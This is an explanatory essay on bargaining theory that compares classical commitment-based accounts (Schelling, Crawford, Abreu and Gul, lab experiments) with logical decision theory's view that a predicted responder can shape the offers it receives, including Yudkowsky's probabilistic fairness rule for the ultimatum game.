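# Can a bargainer determine how the other side responds? Prediction, commitment and fair division

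## The bargaining games and the question in dispute

Bargaining theory studies agents who can gain something together but must first agree on how to divide it. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and draws on decision theory, the study of what makes a single choice rational. The writers discussed here disagree about whether, when an agent adopts a bargaining policy, its counterpart (the other agent in the bargain) will respond as the agent wants. For example, a seller who resolves never to take less than half of the gain would like buyers to learn or guess this and offer half. Buyers may do that, but they may also have made a resolution of their own.

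Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) gives the example of a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to a buyer. They are the only seller and the only buyer in town, so there is no market price to appeal to. A sale at any price between those two values leaves both better off, and they have to divide the $3,000 gain. At $5,300, the seller gets a tenth of it. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more, the seller can either accept that tenth or walk away, which leaves both with no gain.

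### Two games over $10

The ultimatum game is a very simple version of this situation. An experimenter provides $10 for two players who will meet only once. One player, the proposer, offers a split. The other, the responder, either accepts, and the money is divided that way, or refuses, and both get nothing. There are no counteroffers. The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they don't reach a bargain. It is zero for both players in the examples that follow unless stated otherwise.

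In the demand game, both players name an amount at the same time, without knowing what the other is naming. If the two demands add up to $10 or less, as $3 and $7 do, they are compatible and each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, as $4 and $7 do, both players get nothing.

Theorists differ on what should happen when the demands leave money over, and Connell and Rasmusen compare several rules in *Splitting a Pie*. Under the rule just given, demands of $2 and $3 leave $5 unclaimed, which they find an odd way for a successful bargain to end. A "split the difference" rule divides the unclaimed $5 equally, for totals of $4.50 and $5.50. Proportional sharing, which they prefer, divides the whole $10 in the ratio of the demands, for $4 and $6. Under all of these rules, both bargainers still get nothing if their demands exceed the whole. Without that penalty, nobody would have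 a reason to ask for less than everything, because asking for more has no other downside.

Two demands, $5 (an even share) and $8, are enough to follow most of the dispute. An agent can demand $8, insist on $5, or yield. An agent that insists on $5 will not settle for less, so if it meets a demand for $8, both sides get nothing. A yielding agent accepts anything better than disagreement, so it takes whatever the other side leaves, which is $2 against a demand for $8 and $5 against a demand for $5. Kambe (2013), in *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining*, models a very similar player, who gives in to an incompatible demand at once unless it would leave her with less than the minimum she will accept. Two yielding agents have no demand to yield to, so we assume they split the money evenly. The payoffs are then as follows, with the row agent's first.

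| | Demand $8 | Insist on $5 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand $8** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | $8, $2 |
| **Insist on $5** | $0, $0 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| **Yield** | $2, $8 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |

Removing the middle row and middle column leaves the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves ($8). Both swerving is second best ($5), swerving alone is worse ($2), and a crash is worst ($0). Any two-player game with payoffs in this order is Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove.

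The question matters most for the middle option. An agent that insists on $5 hopes that doing so will lead a counterpart who would otherwise have demanded $8 to demand $5 instead. If it does, the agent gets $5, but if the counterpart demands $8 anyway, the agent gets nothing. Yielding would have got the agent $2 in either case. Insisting therefore earns more on average only if it brings the counterpart down more than two times in five, and the rules of the game don't determine how often that happens.

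### What equilibrium settles

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the most, taking the other player's choice as fixed. The best response to a demand for $8 is to yield, since $2 is more than nothing, and the best response to yielding is to demand $8. When each player's choice is a best response to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Nash (1951) called this an equilibrium point in *Non-Cooperative Games* and made it the basis of a theory of players who act independently and do not communicate.

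The table has three equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In two of them, one agent demands $8 and the other yields; in the third, both demand $5. The full demand game, where a player may name any amount, has infinitely many equilibria, because any two demands that add up to exactly $10 form one. If the demands are $8 and $2, the player asking for $8 gains nothing by asking for more, because the demands would then exceed $10, and it loses by asking for less. The same is true of the player asking for $2. This reasoning doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so it also applies to $5 and $5, $9.99 and one cent, and every other split of the $10.

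All these splits lie on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. But not every equilibrium does. If both players demand the whole $10, both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only its own demand, so this is also an equilibrium.

There are also equilibria in which the players choose at random, and some of these end in disagreement fairly often. Connell and Rasmusen work out the case where each player picks between a low demand and a high one, which together add up to the whole, and the players share proportionally if both choose the low one. If the demands are $2 and $8, their formulas imply that each player asks for $8 with probability 60%. The demands then exceed the total 36% of the time, and each player averages $3.20, compared with $5 from an even split. This happens even though each player knows the whole game and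 is playing a best response.

An agent that knows the outcome will be an equilibrium still knows very little about what its counterpart will do. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which equilibrium the players will reach, or ought to reach. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to get a single answer. One is to state general properties that any solution should have and deduce that only one outcome fits. The other is to model the negotiation itself as a game and solve that game. The first way produces a bargaining solution, a rule that gives one division for every bargaining problem. For a simple sum of money, Nash's rule gives an even split. An agent may know and like such a rule without knowing whether the other side will follow it.

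At this stage, the ultimatum game leaves the split as undetermined as the demand game does, even though its players move in order. A responder's strategy lists a reply to every offer it might receive. Suppose the strategy is to refuse anything under $5. The proposer's best response is to offer $5, and the responder then loses nothing by keeping its strategy, because it never has to carry out the refusal. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true with $7 or any other figure in place of $5.

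Game theorists usually narrow the set of equilibria by asking whether the responder would carry out the refusal. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which the strategies remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that the players do not expect to reach. The standard way to find it is to start from the last move and work backwards. A responder offered $1 is choosing between $1 and nothing, so it accepts, as it would any larger offer. Knowing this, the proposer has no reason to offer more than $1. The teaching text *Sequential games* shows that this leaves two subgame-perfect equilibria when offers are in whole dollars. In one, the proposer offers $1 to a responder who would refuse $0. In the other, the proposer offers nothing and the responder, who gets nothing either way, accepts. The proposer keeps at least $9 in both. Subgame perfection rules out the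 threat to refuse anything under $5 as not credible, because the responder would lose money by carrying it out.

Human responders often refuse low offers, contrary to the subgame-perfect prediction. In one set of experimental results that Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. A proposer who faced these responders would average $4.80 by offering $5 and $1.80 by offering $1, so the subgame-perfect offer would have been close to the worst one available. A proposer would have been foolish to count on responders accepting it, though this doesn't show that the responders were reasoning well, since each refusal cost them money.

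### Collective action and bargaining

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes two kinds of cooperation problem that are easily confused. In a collective-action problem, the agents agree on which outcome they would like to move to, but their incentives make it hard to reach. In a bargaining problem, there are several efficient outcomes (those on the Pareto boundary), and each agent prefers a different one. DiGiovanni is writing about conflict between advanced AI systems, but the distinction is a general one.

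The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example of collective action. Suppose that each of two agents can pay $1 to give the other $3. If both pay, each ends up $2 ahead. But whatever the other does, an agent saves $1 by not paying. Not paying is therefore always the best response, and both end up with nothing, although both would prefer the outcome where each has $2. If they can make conditional commitments, they can solve the problem neatly by each committing to pay if and only if the other does.

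That device helps much less in the $5-or-$8 example. Two agents can each commit to accept an efficient split if the other does, but they still have to settle whether the split is $5 and $5 or $8 and $2. DiGiovanni describes collective-action problems as posed by nature and bargaining problems as posed by other agents, and sees no obvious guarantee that more capable agents will find bargaining problems any easier. Chicken and the ultimatum game are the standard examples of such problems.

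The two are less distinct than the examples suggest, as DiGiovanni acknowledges in a note. If the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can tie their choices to a shared coin toss, they can agree that both will pay on heads and only the second agent will pay on tails. The first agent then averages $2.50 and the second $0.50. Both still do better than if neither had paid, and no other arrangement would be better for both. But the second agent would prefer the deal in which both always pay, so the agents can now disagree about how to divide the gains.

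### Three theories of the responder's choice

Whether a responder ought to refuse $1 depends partly on what makes a choice rational. Decision theorists have several accounts of this, three of which matter for the dispute. Yudkowsky applies each of the three to the ultimatum game and favours the last.

Under causal decision theory, the academic standard, an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Once a responder has been offered $1, refusing causes only the loss of that dollar, so the responder should accept. A proposer who knows this should offer $1.

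Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, counting everything the act is evidence for. The theory's recommendations can differ from those of causal decision theory when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Here both theories recommend accepting, because the responder has already seen the $1 offer and refusing can no longer be evidence of a higher one.

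Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If the proposer worked out the responder's reply before making an offer, the reply affects the size of the offer as well as whether it is accepted. Some versions are updateless, meaning the agent keeps to the policy that looked best before certain information arrived. An updateless responder can refuse $1 even after seeing the offer, because a policy of refusing such offers would have led a proposer who foresaw it to offer more. But if the experimenter has capped offers at $2, the proposer could not have offered more, and Yudkowsky's LDT responder accepts $2.

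These theories and equilibrium concepts underlie three answers to the opening question. According to classical bargaining theory, an agent's policy influences its counterpart when the agent has committed to the policy and the counterpart can see the commitment before choosing. According to the LDT view, prediction can replace a visible commitment, and a responder whose reasoning the proposer understands can make low offers unprofitable by refusing them often enough. According to DiGiovanni, no policy guarantees the response an agent wants, because the counterpart may have decided, for the same strategic reasons as the agent, not to let its demand depend on the agent's.

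## The classical view: influence comes from a commitment the other side can see

Under subgame perfection, a responder's threat to refuse low offers is not credible, but in classical bargaining theory the responder can make it credible through commitment. A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that one cannot undo, or can undo only by accepting a penalty. Before any offer arrives, the responder can make itself unable to accept a low one, or arrange to incur a penalty if it does. A proposer who sees the commitment must either make a good offer or get nothing.

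Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, developed this idea for bargains in which both sides know the whole range of outcomes they would prefer to no agreement. Whatever outcome they settle on, at least one of them would have taken less, and the other knows it. Each concedes only if he thinks the other won't. Schelling concluded that the logic of the situation does not determine the outcome, and he looked instead at tactics, above all giving up one's own freedom of choice. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it constantly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

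His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying at all. He can show the seller the bet and no longer has to convince him of anything false. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

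The forfeit has to be large enough. If it were only $1,000, the buyer would still gain from buying at any price below $19,000, and a seller who realized this could hold out for nearly that much.

### A responder bound to refuse less than $9

Suppose the responder in the $10 ultimatum game has publicly bound itself to refuse anything under $9, and offers are in whole dollars. The proposer can offer $9 and keep $1, or offer less and get nothing, so it offers $9. Without the commitment it would have offered $1 at most. The proposer need not care about fairness or have a theory of how the responder thinks, as long as it prefers $1 to nothing. The responder never has to refuse an offer. Schelling observed that the more certain a threatener is to carry out a threat, the less likely it is to have to.

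This works only if the commitment is irrevocable, the proposer knows about it, and it comes before any commitment the proposer makes.

The commitment must be irrevocable. If the responder can release itself, it will do so when offered $1, and a proposer who foresees this will offer $1. Commitments that look firm are often revocable in practice. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so it has reason to agree. Schelling suggested that the buyer could bet with many people at once, which might make it too expensive to bring them all into the negotiation. Vague terms also weaken a commitment. If a union has staked its reputation on a raise in line with productivity, management can argue that a smaller raise meets that description.

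If the commitment is firm but the proposer doesn't know about it, the proposer offers $1, as it would to anyone else. The responder then has to refuse, and gets nothing where an uncommitted responder would have got $1. Much of Schelling's essay is therefore about publicity. Union officials who want $2, and expect management to offer $1.60, may stir up their members until the officials couldn't accept less even if they wanted to. This helps only if management can see that the officials have lost control. Similarly, a government that negotiates under limits set by its legislature has a firm position if its partners can see that the legislature won't meet again in time to change those limits.

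The order of commitments matters because a proposer can use the same tactic. If the proposer has already bound itself to offer no more than $1, a responder who knows this does best to accept. A responder who binds itself to $9 anyway only makes disagreement certain. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said the same about $19,000. Both can commit equally well, and the one who speaks first gets nearly everything. He compared this to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. A successful commitment leaves the counterpart knowing that it has the last chance to prevent disagreement.

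### When both sides try to commit

Schelling then changed the example so that the two bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer once he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale, even though both wanted one. Being unreachable can be an advantage, since someone who cannot receive letters cannot be deterred by one from committing, and a counterpart who knows this may hold back from committing. After a deadlock, both sides want to undo the commitments, but they disagree about how, because each way leads to a different price.

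Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled commitments that may or may not hold. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to stand by its own or back down and accept what the other has left for it. Backing down carries a penalty, which each side learns only after making its demand. Neither side sees the other's penalty, but both know how likely each possible penalty is. If both sides find the penalty too large to back down, the bargaining ends in disagreement.

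*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's finding that disagreement can occur, and that when high costs of backing down are improbable, every equilibrium carries some risk of it. This is surprising, because deadlock should be rare when bargainers are unlikely to face high costs of backing down. A plausible explanation is that the low probability also makes ambitious demands more tempting, since the other side will probably be free to give way.

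Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model gives a similar result that is easier to calculate. Each bargainer either waits or tries, at little or no cost, to bind itself to a demand, and an attempt succeeds only with a certain probability. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), the model has a unique equilibrium, in which both bargainers try to commit to the entire sum.

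An example shows why. Suppose two bargainers are dividing $10, and an attempt to commit to taking all of it succeeds half the time. Assume also that two uncommitted bargainers split the money evenly, and that an uncommitted bargainer accepts whatever a committed one leaves. If the counterpart waits, trying to commit yields $7.50 on average and waiting yields $5. If the counterpart also tries, trying yields $3.75 and waiting yields $2.50. Trying is better in both cases, so both try. They deadlock and get nothing a quarter of the time, and average $3.75 each, although both would have had $5 if neither had tried. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so here trying to win a bargaining problem has also created a collective-action problem.

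If attempts to commit never fail but cost a little, a bargainer who is sure that its counterpart will end up bound to demand the whole $10 does better to wait, because trying would cost money and gain nothing. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes in this case: one side gets everything, the other side gets everything, or there is a high probability of conflict.

Deadlock in these models comes largely from uncertainty about which commitments will hold. Chlaß and Miettinen point to other models in which both sides know the penalties for revoking a commitment and decide for themselves whether to revoke. Bargainers in those models reach efficient outcomes, and commitment typically affects only how much each side gets.

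Commitment may even be enough to select one division. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a later paper by Dutta, presents a model in which how firmly a bargainer can hold its position depends on what the other side demands. A modest demand leaves the counterpart room to retreat, which makes it harder for the counterpart to claim it has none. As the penalty for conceding becomes high, the model predicts a single outcome, Kalai's bargaining solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion. Extreme demands are therefore less effective in this model than Schelling's first-mover examples might suggest.

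Commitments can also wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments decay at random times, after which a bargainer can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible commitments and reach agreement when one decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side loses by waiting but hopes the other will give up first.

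### Obstinate bargainers and their imitators

A bargainer may not need a binding device if its counterpart is unsure whether the bargainer is willing to give way. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this doubt. Two players divide a sum of 1. Each has a small probability of being obstinate. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and never accepts less. An ordinary player wants as much as it can get, as soon as it can get it. Each player knows its own type but not its counterpart's.

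Ordinary players start by imitating obstinate ones, because revealing that one is ordinary amounts to losing. Suppose player 1 has revealed that it is ordinary and player 2 has not. Player 1 gains from holding out only if player 2 settles for less. The longer player 2 holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, so player 1 must eventually give in. Player 2 knows this and would not settle for less shortly before that moment, so player 1 has no reason to wait until then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment. When the players can make offers frequently, player 1 therefore concedes almost at once.

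The only decision left for an ordinary player is how long to keep up the imitation. Let the demands be a₁ and a₂, which add up to more than 1. If player 2 concedes, it gets what player 1's demand leaves, 1 − a₁. If player 1 concedes first, player 2 gets a₂, which is a₁ + a₂ − 1 more.

Waiting is costly because a later payoff is worth less. If player 2's discount rate is r₂, waiting for a short time dt costs it r₂(1 − a₁)dt. Let λ₁ be the rate at which player 1 concedes, as player 2 sees it. During the same short time, player 1 concedes with probability λ₁dt, so player 2's expected gain from waiting is λ₁(a₁ + a₂ − 1)dt. In equilibrium, the cost and the gain must be equal. If player 1 conceded faster, player 2 would never want to concede itself, and if player 1 conceded more slowly, player 2 would give up immediately. Setting the two equal gives

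λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Player 2's rate is the same expression with the labels exchanged. Levin (2006) derives the rate from the same condition in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes with the same title as Abreu and Gul's paper. A player's concession rate depends on its counterpart's impatience, because an impatient counterpart needs a higher chance of an early concession to make waiting worthwhile.

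Suppose each player demands 0.6, has a discount rate of 0.1 per period, and has a 5% chance of being obstinate. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per period. The probability that a given player would still be holding out after t periods is e^(−0.2t), or about 37% after five periods. The chance that a player still holding out then is obstinate is 5/37, or about 14%, up from 5% at the start. After ten periods, that chance is about 37%. After about 15 periods, e^(−0.2t) has fallen to 5%, so any players still holding out are obstinate and will never agree.

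Permanent disagreement requires two obstinate players, so its chance in this example is only one in 400. Delay causes the larger loss. An ordinary player can do no better than concede immediately, which gives it 0.4 of the sum. If the sum is $10, its expected payoff is $4, compared with $5 from an immediate even split, so neither player gains from their both having made the other doubt that they will yield.

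A greedier demand makes matters worse for the player who makes it. If player 2 demands 0.7 instead, with everything else the same, player 1 concedes at a rate of 0.133 and player 2 at only 0.1. At those rates, ordinary players on player 1's side would all have conceded after about 22 periods, and those on player 2's side after about 30. This can't happen in equilibrium, because player 2 would concede at once when it knew that it was facing an obstinate player, and player 1, anticipating this, would have held out a little longer. Both sides must therefore run out of ordinary players at the same moment, which requires player 2 to concede at the very start with a probability of about 53%. Player 1's expected payoff rises to about 0.46, while player 2 still gets 0.4 if it is ordinary.

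This effect grows stronger as obstinacy becomes rarer. If the chance of obstinacy on each side is one in a million, a player who demands 0.7 against 0.6 gives in immediately about 97% of the time. Abreu and Gul also let players choose among many obstinate demands to imitate. In that version, as obstinacy becomes vanishingly rare on both sides, delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates, so player 1 gets r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Equally patient players get half each, and a player whose counterpart is twice as impatient gets two thirds. A player who demands exactly this share ensures that any counterpart with an incompatible demand has the slower concession rate, and therefore almost always gives in at the start.

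This result is the classical view's best argument that mutual reasoning can lead to a definite division. It also doesn't depend much on the bargaining procedure. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, where both sides know everything about each other and impatience alone determines the outcome, the division depends on how quickly each side can reply to an offer. By contrast, in Abreu and Gul's model, once the players have chosen their opening demands, the timing of offers makes no difference as long as both can make them often.

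But the even split between equally patient players depends on their having similar reputations. If the chance of obstinacy vanishes on one side only, the other side gets the largest share that any of its obstinate types demands. The kinds of obstinacy also matter. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that the procedure could affect the outcome again if some players demanded one share but would accept somewhat less. They also note that Compte and Jehiel found that delay persists in a related model even as obstinacy becomes vanishingly rare. Using the theory to predict a counterpart requires knowing which kinds of obstinate bargainer the counterpart thinks it might face, and how likely it thinks they are.

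### Commitment in the laboratory

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model, with obstinate types built into the design. Subjects imitated these types, which is the model's central prediction, and the paper describes the data as qualitatively consistent with the theory. Some subjects did the opposite and opened with accommodating demands.

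Chlaß and Miettinen tested the simpler case of a responder who can bind herself before the offer. They divided 288 students in Jena among three versions of an ultimatum game over €12. If the players failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so agreement gained the pair €10. In the first version, nobody could commit. In the second, the responder could announce a binding minimum before the offer. In the third, both players could announce binding minimums at the same time. Each participant played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

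If the players cared only about money, a responder who could commit should have demanded €10. That would leave the proposer with the €2 she would get even without an agreement, and Chlaß and Miettinen assume that a player who is indifferent chooses agreement. No responder demanded that much. Over the two versions with commitment, the average demand was about €6.45, and the most common was €6, half of the €12. Some participants were willing to ask for more, since seven proposers claimed €10 or more for themselves, 39 times in total. Responders who could commit had the same strategic advantage as proposers in the ordinary game, but they used it less aggressively.

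When both sides could commit, proposers also tended to commit to an even split. In theory they had nothing to gain by this, because a proposer who waits can see the responder's minimum and match it. Deadlock did not become a serious problem, as almost all pairs in both commitment versions reached agreement in later rounds, while refusals remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

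The experiment counts against the prediction that people will take everything a commitment allows. It is weaker evidence on whether they could have done so, since nobody tried a commitment of €10 and we don't know how proposers would have responded. An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, comes closer to testing that. Responders chose both a minimum offer and a cost they would pay for backing down, and proposers saw both before making an offer. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the commitment credible, but responders often chose costs too low for this. Responders also committed in much the same way whether or not they knew the proposer's commitment, which would lead to deadlock if both sides chose ambitious demands.

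### Influence and unequal power to commit

On the classical view, an agent may get almost the whole gain if only it can bind itself, as the responder bound to $9 does. If both agents can bind themselves, that advantage disappears. Chlaß and Miettinen cite work by Renou and by Bade and colleagues on commitments that are free, permanent and certain to succeed. When players can make such commitments, any equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome. In the demand game, every division of the $10 therefore remains possible.

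Influence therefore depends on some difference between the agents, such as who can commit first or whose commitments are easier to see. Schelling thought that outside his imaginary culture this difference depended mostly on the particular people and institutions involved, because there is no simple, universal way to make a binding commitment. An agent may be able to bind itself and publicise that it has done so, but it cannot ensure that its counterpart is still uncommitted when the news arrives. If the counterpart is already bound to an incompatible demand, the agent's commitment guarantees that both get nothing.

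## The view that a predicted responder shapes the offers it receives

On the classical view, a responder can get $9 only by making a binding commitment that the proposer can see. Supporters of logical decision theory think the responder can get $9 without one, because a proposer who works out that the responder will refuse $1 has the same reason to offer more as one who has seen a binding promise to refuse. Yudkowsky makes this case in *Ultimatum Game*, and *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the underlying theory.

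### Choosing a policy instead of a reply

A causal responder compares accepting the offer in front of it with refusing it, while an LDT responder compares whole policies, each with a reply to every possible offer. Arbital gives the rule for choosing among them, which in slightly simplified notation is to pick the policy π with the highest value of

Σ U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o)

Here Q is the agent's own decision procedure, o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is how much the agent values o. P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of o, supposing it is a logical fact that Q outputs π. The agent finds the best policy, then looks up that policy's reply to the offer it has actually received.

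If the proposer predicts perfectly and cares only about money, a policy of accepting any offer scores $1 by this rule, and a policy of refusing anything under $5 scores $5. The responder therefore prefers the second policy and keeps to it even if a $1 offer arrives.

Arbital uses a thought experiment called Parfit's Hitchhiker to show why an agent might stick to such a policy. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take you to town if you promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. But if you would then refuse to pay, the driver can tell and leaves you in the desert. An LDT agent promises to pay and then pays. Refusing $1 in the ultimatum game is similar, because the agent gives up money at the end to avoid the worse treatment that agents unwilling to do so get at the start.

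A classical theorist can agree that the traveller would benefit from a way to bind himself. The dispute is over whether he needs one. Arbital claims that LDT agents never need to bind themselves, because they never wish that their later selves would choose differently. It accepts that visible commitments are still useful in practice, since others may not be sure how an agent reasons.

The formula is incomplete because nobody has a general definition of the supposition marked by ▷. Arbital describes two methods that work in special cases. One adds "Q outputs π" to a proof system as a premise and deduces what follows. The other represents the output as part of a causal model and sets its value directly. Both are good enough for simple games, including those where only one player is an LDT agent.

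### When only one side is an LDT agent

Yudkowsky assumes that the two players know each other's algorithms and can predict each other by simulation, proof or more abstract reasoning. If an LDT proposer meets a causal responder, it offers $1 and the responder accepts. In one version of LDT, the proposer reaches this offer by searching for proofs. It first looks for a proof that some offer will get it $10. It finds none, because it would have to offer nothing and the responder would have no reason to accept. It then looks for a proof that some offer will get it $9, and finds one for the offer of $1.

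When a causal proposer meets an updateless LDT responder, the responder has the advantage instead. It also starts its search at $10, but it can't prove that any policy will get it that much, because a proposer left with nothing has no reason to make the offer. It then looks for a policy that gets it $9 and finds that refusing anything less works. The proposer simulates the responder's reply to each offer from $1 to $9, finds that it accepts only $9, and offers that. An evidential proposer does the same.

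The publicly bound responder got the same result in the classical example, and the proposer's situation is much the same in both cases. Arbital notes that a causal proposer treats an LDT responder as an odd feature of the environment that happens to refuse low offers. But the responder gets this result only if the proposer knows, or thinks it likely enough, that it is facing such a responder.

How sure the proposer must be that the responder will refuse a low offer depends on how much the responder demands. Suppose the proposer thinks it is facing either an LDT responder who refuses anything under $9 or a causal responder who will take $1. Offering $9 guarantees the proposer $1. Offering $1 gets it $9 if the responder is causal and nothing otherwise. So the proposer should offer $9 only if it is more than about 89% sure that it is facing the LDT responder. If the LDT responder insisted on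 only $5, a little over 44% would be enough. A responder whose reasoning is hard to predict may therefore have to ask for less.

### When both sides are LDT agents

Yudkowsky admits that the case of two LDT agents is less straightforward. If LDT simply meant doing whatever you would have committed to do, the two would be like Schelling's bargainers by letter, each trying to commit before the other. Yudkowsky calls this precommitment warfare, and sees no obvious way for either side to commit "logically first". Suppose both agents can rewrite their own code. If the proposer would offer $9 on seeing that the responder had rewritten itself to accept only $9, the responder will rewrite itself that way. The proposer must therefore not be an agent that gives in like this. For the same reason, the responder must not be an agent that accepts $1 from a proposer that has rewritten itself to offer no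 more.

This reasoning doesn't produce a division. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system, and Arbital also says the case has no proven solution. Yudkowsky informally suggests what an equilibrium between LDT agents might look like.

The argument begins with a responder who thinks that $5 each is fair. One reason to think so is that $5 is each player's Shapley value, the average amount a player adds to the total across all the orders in which the players could join. Whoever joins second adds the whole $10, and each player joins second in half of the orders.

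The responder doesn't know whether the proposer has the same idea of fairness. If it refused everything below $5, then two agents whose estimates of the fair share differed by a cent could end up with nothing. If it accepted everything below $5, a proposer who predicted this would offer less than $5. Yudkowsky's solution is for the responder to accept any offer of $5 or more, and to accept a lower offer q with probability

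p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The results are as follows.

| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.991 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.983 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.977 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.971 | $0.55 |

Yudkowsky's own figures for the $4 offer, $4.98 and $3.32, are slightly lower because they use a probability rounded to 83%.

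The proposer's expected gain is the amount it keeps, 10 − q, multiplied by p. If the exponent were 1, the expected gain would be $5 for every offer, and a selfish proposer would have no reason to choose $5 over $1. If the exponent were below 1, the proposer would gain by offering less. An exponent slightly above 1 makes $5 the best offer, and the expected gain falls a little with each further cut in the offer.

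A steeper slope would punish unfair offers more, but it would also waste more money. With an exponent of 2, the responder would accept $4 only 69% of the time, so the proposer's expected gain from that offer would fall to $4.17 and the responder's to $2.78. The extra punishment would be pointless against a proposer who predicts well and cares only about money, since even the gentle slope makes $5 its best offer. It would also be costly if the proposer had made an honest mistake. Yudkowsky gives this possibility as a reason not to retaliate harder, in a passage that *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on using the rule in everyday life, adapts to the $10 game. With the exponent at 1.01, a responder accepts an offer of $4.99 about 99.8% of the time, so small differences of opinion cost almost nothing.

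Larger differences are expensive even with the gentle slope. When the proposer offers $4, the two players together receive $8.32 on average, so the expected result falls short of the Pareto boundary. Yudkowsky accepted this loss because Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution could both stay on the boundary and give agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions, that is, about how much they value each outcome. Yudkowsky's rule, which develops an idea he proposed in 2013, is meant to depart from the boundary as little as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

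On average, a proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 loses about one cent, while the responder loses $1.67. The rule therefore protects the responder only if the proposer notices and cares about very small differences in expected gain.

### Fairness as a focal point

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people can settle on without communicating, because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. Yudkowsky argues that his rule gives the fair division a similar status, because neither side can gain by distorting its estimate of what is fair. A proposer who decides that the responder's fair share is only $3 averages slightly less than one who offers $5. A responder who convinces itself that $3 is fair will always accept $3, so a proposer who knows this will offer no more.

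A responder might also claim too much. To deter this, the proposer must apply the same rule from its side. If the responder insists on $6, the proposer offers $6 with a probability slightly below five sixths, and otherwise makes a lower offer that the responder will refuse. The responder then averages slightly less than the $5 it could have had by asking for that amount.

Yudkowsky considers the more extreme case of a responder that accepts only $9. The proposer could offer $5, which the responder would refuse, leaving both with nothing. Or the proposer could offer $9 half the time and $1 the rest of the time, which would give the responder an average of $4.50 and the proposer 50 cents. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky sets the limit at offering $9 with 55% probability, because the responder then averages $4.95, still below $5. A proposer who always gave in would get $1, so this policy costs the proposer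 about half of that. But a responder who foresees the policy has no reason to demand $9.

One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who can announce its probabilities should settle for half. It could, for example, accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another reader pointed out that this would backfire. The proposer would do best by offering two thirds of the money, or $6.67, which the responder would accept only 44% of the time. The responder would average $2.96 and the proposer $1.48. The responder could choose its probabilities more cleverly, but it would then in effect be demanding more than $5, and a proposer following Yudkowsky's rule would give in just often enough to keep the responder's average below $5.

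The rule can protect a shared idea of fairness, but it doesn't explain why the fair share should be $5. If both players thought that $7 was fair for the responder, the same kind of rule would work just as well. The responder would accept lower offers just rarely enough to keep the proposer's average below $3, and neither player would gain by claiming a different figure. Yudkowsky acknowledges that fairness seems arbitrary here, since he hasn't derived it from any basic principle of decision. According to Arbital, such a derivation may be impossible.

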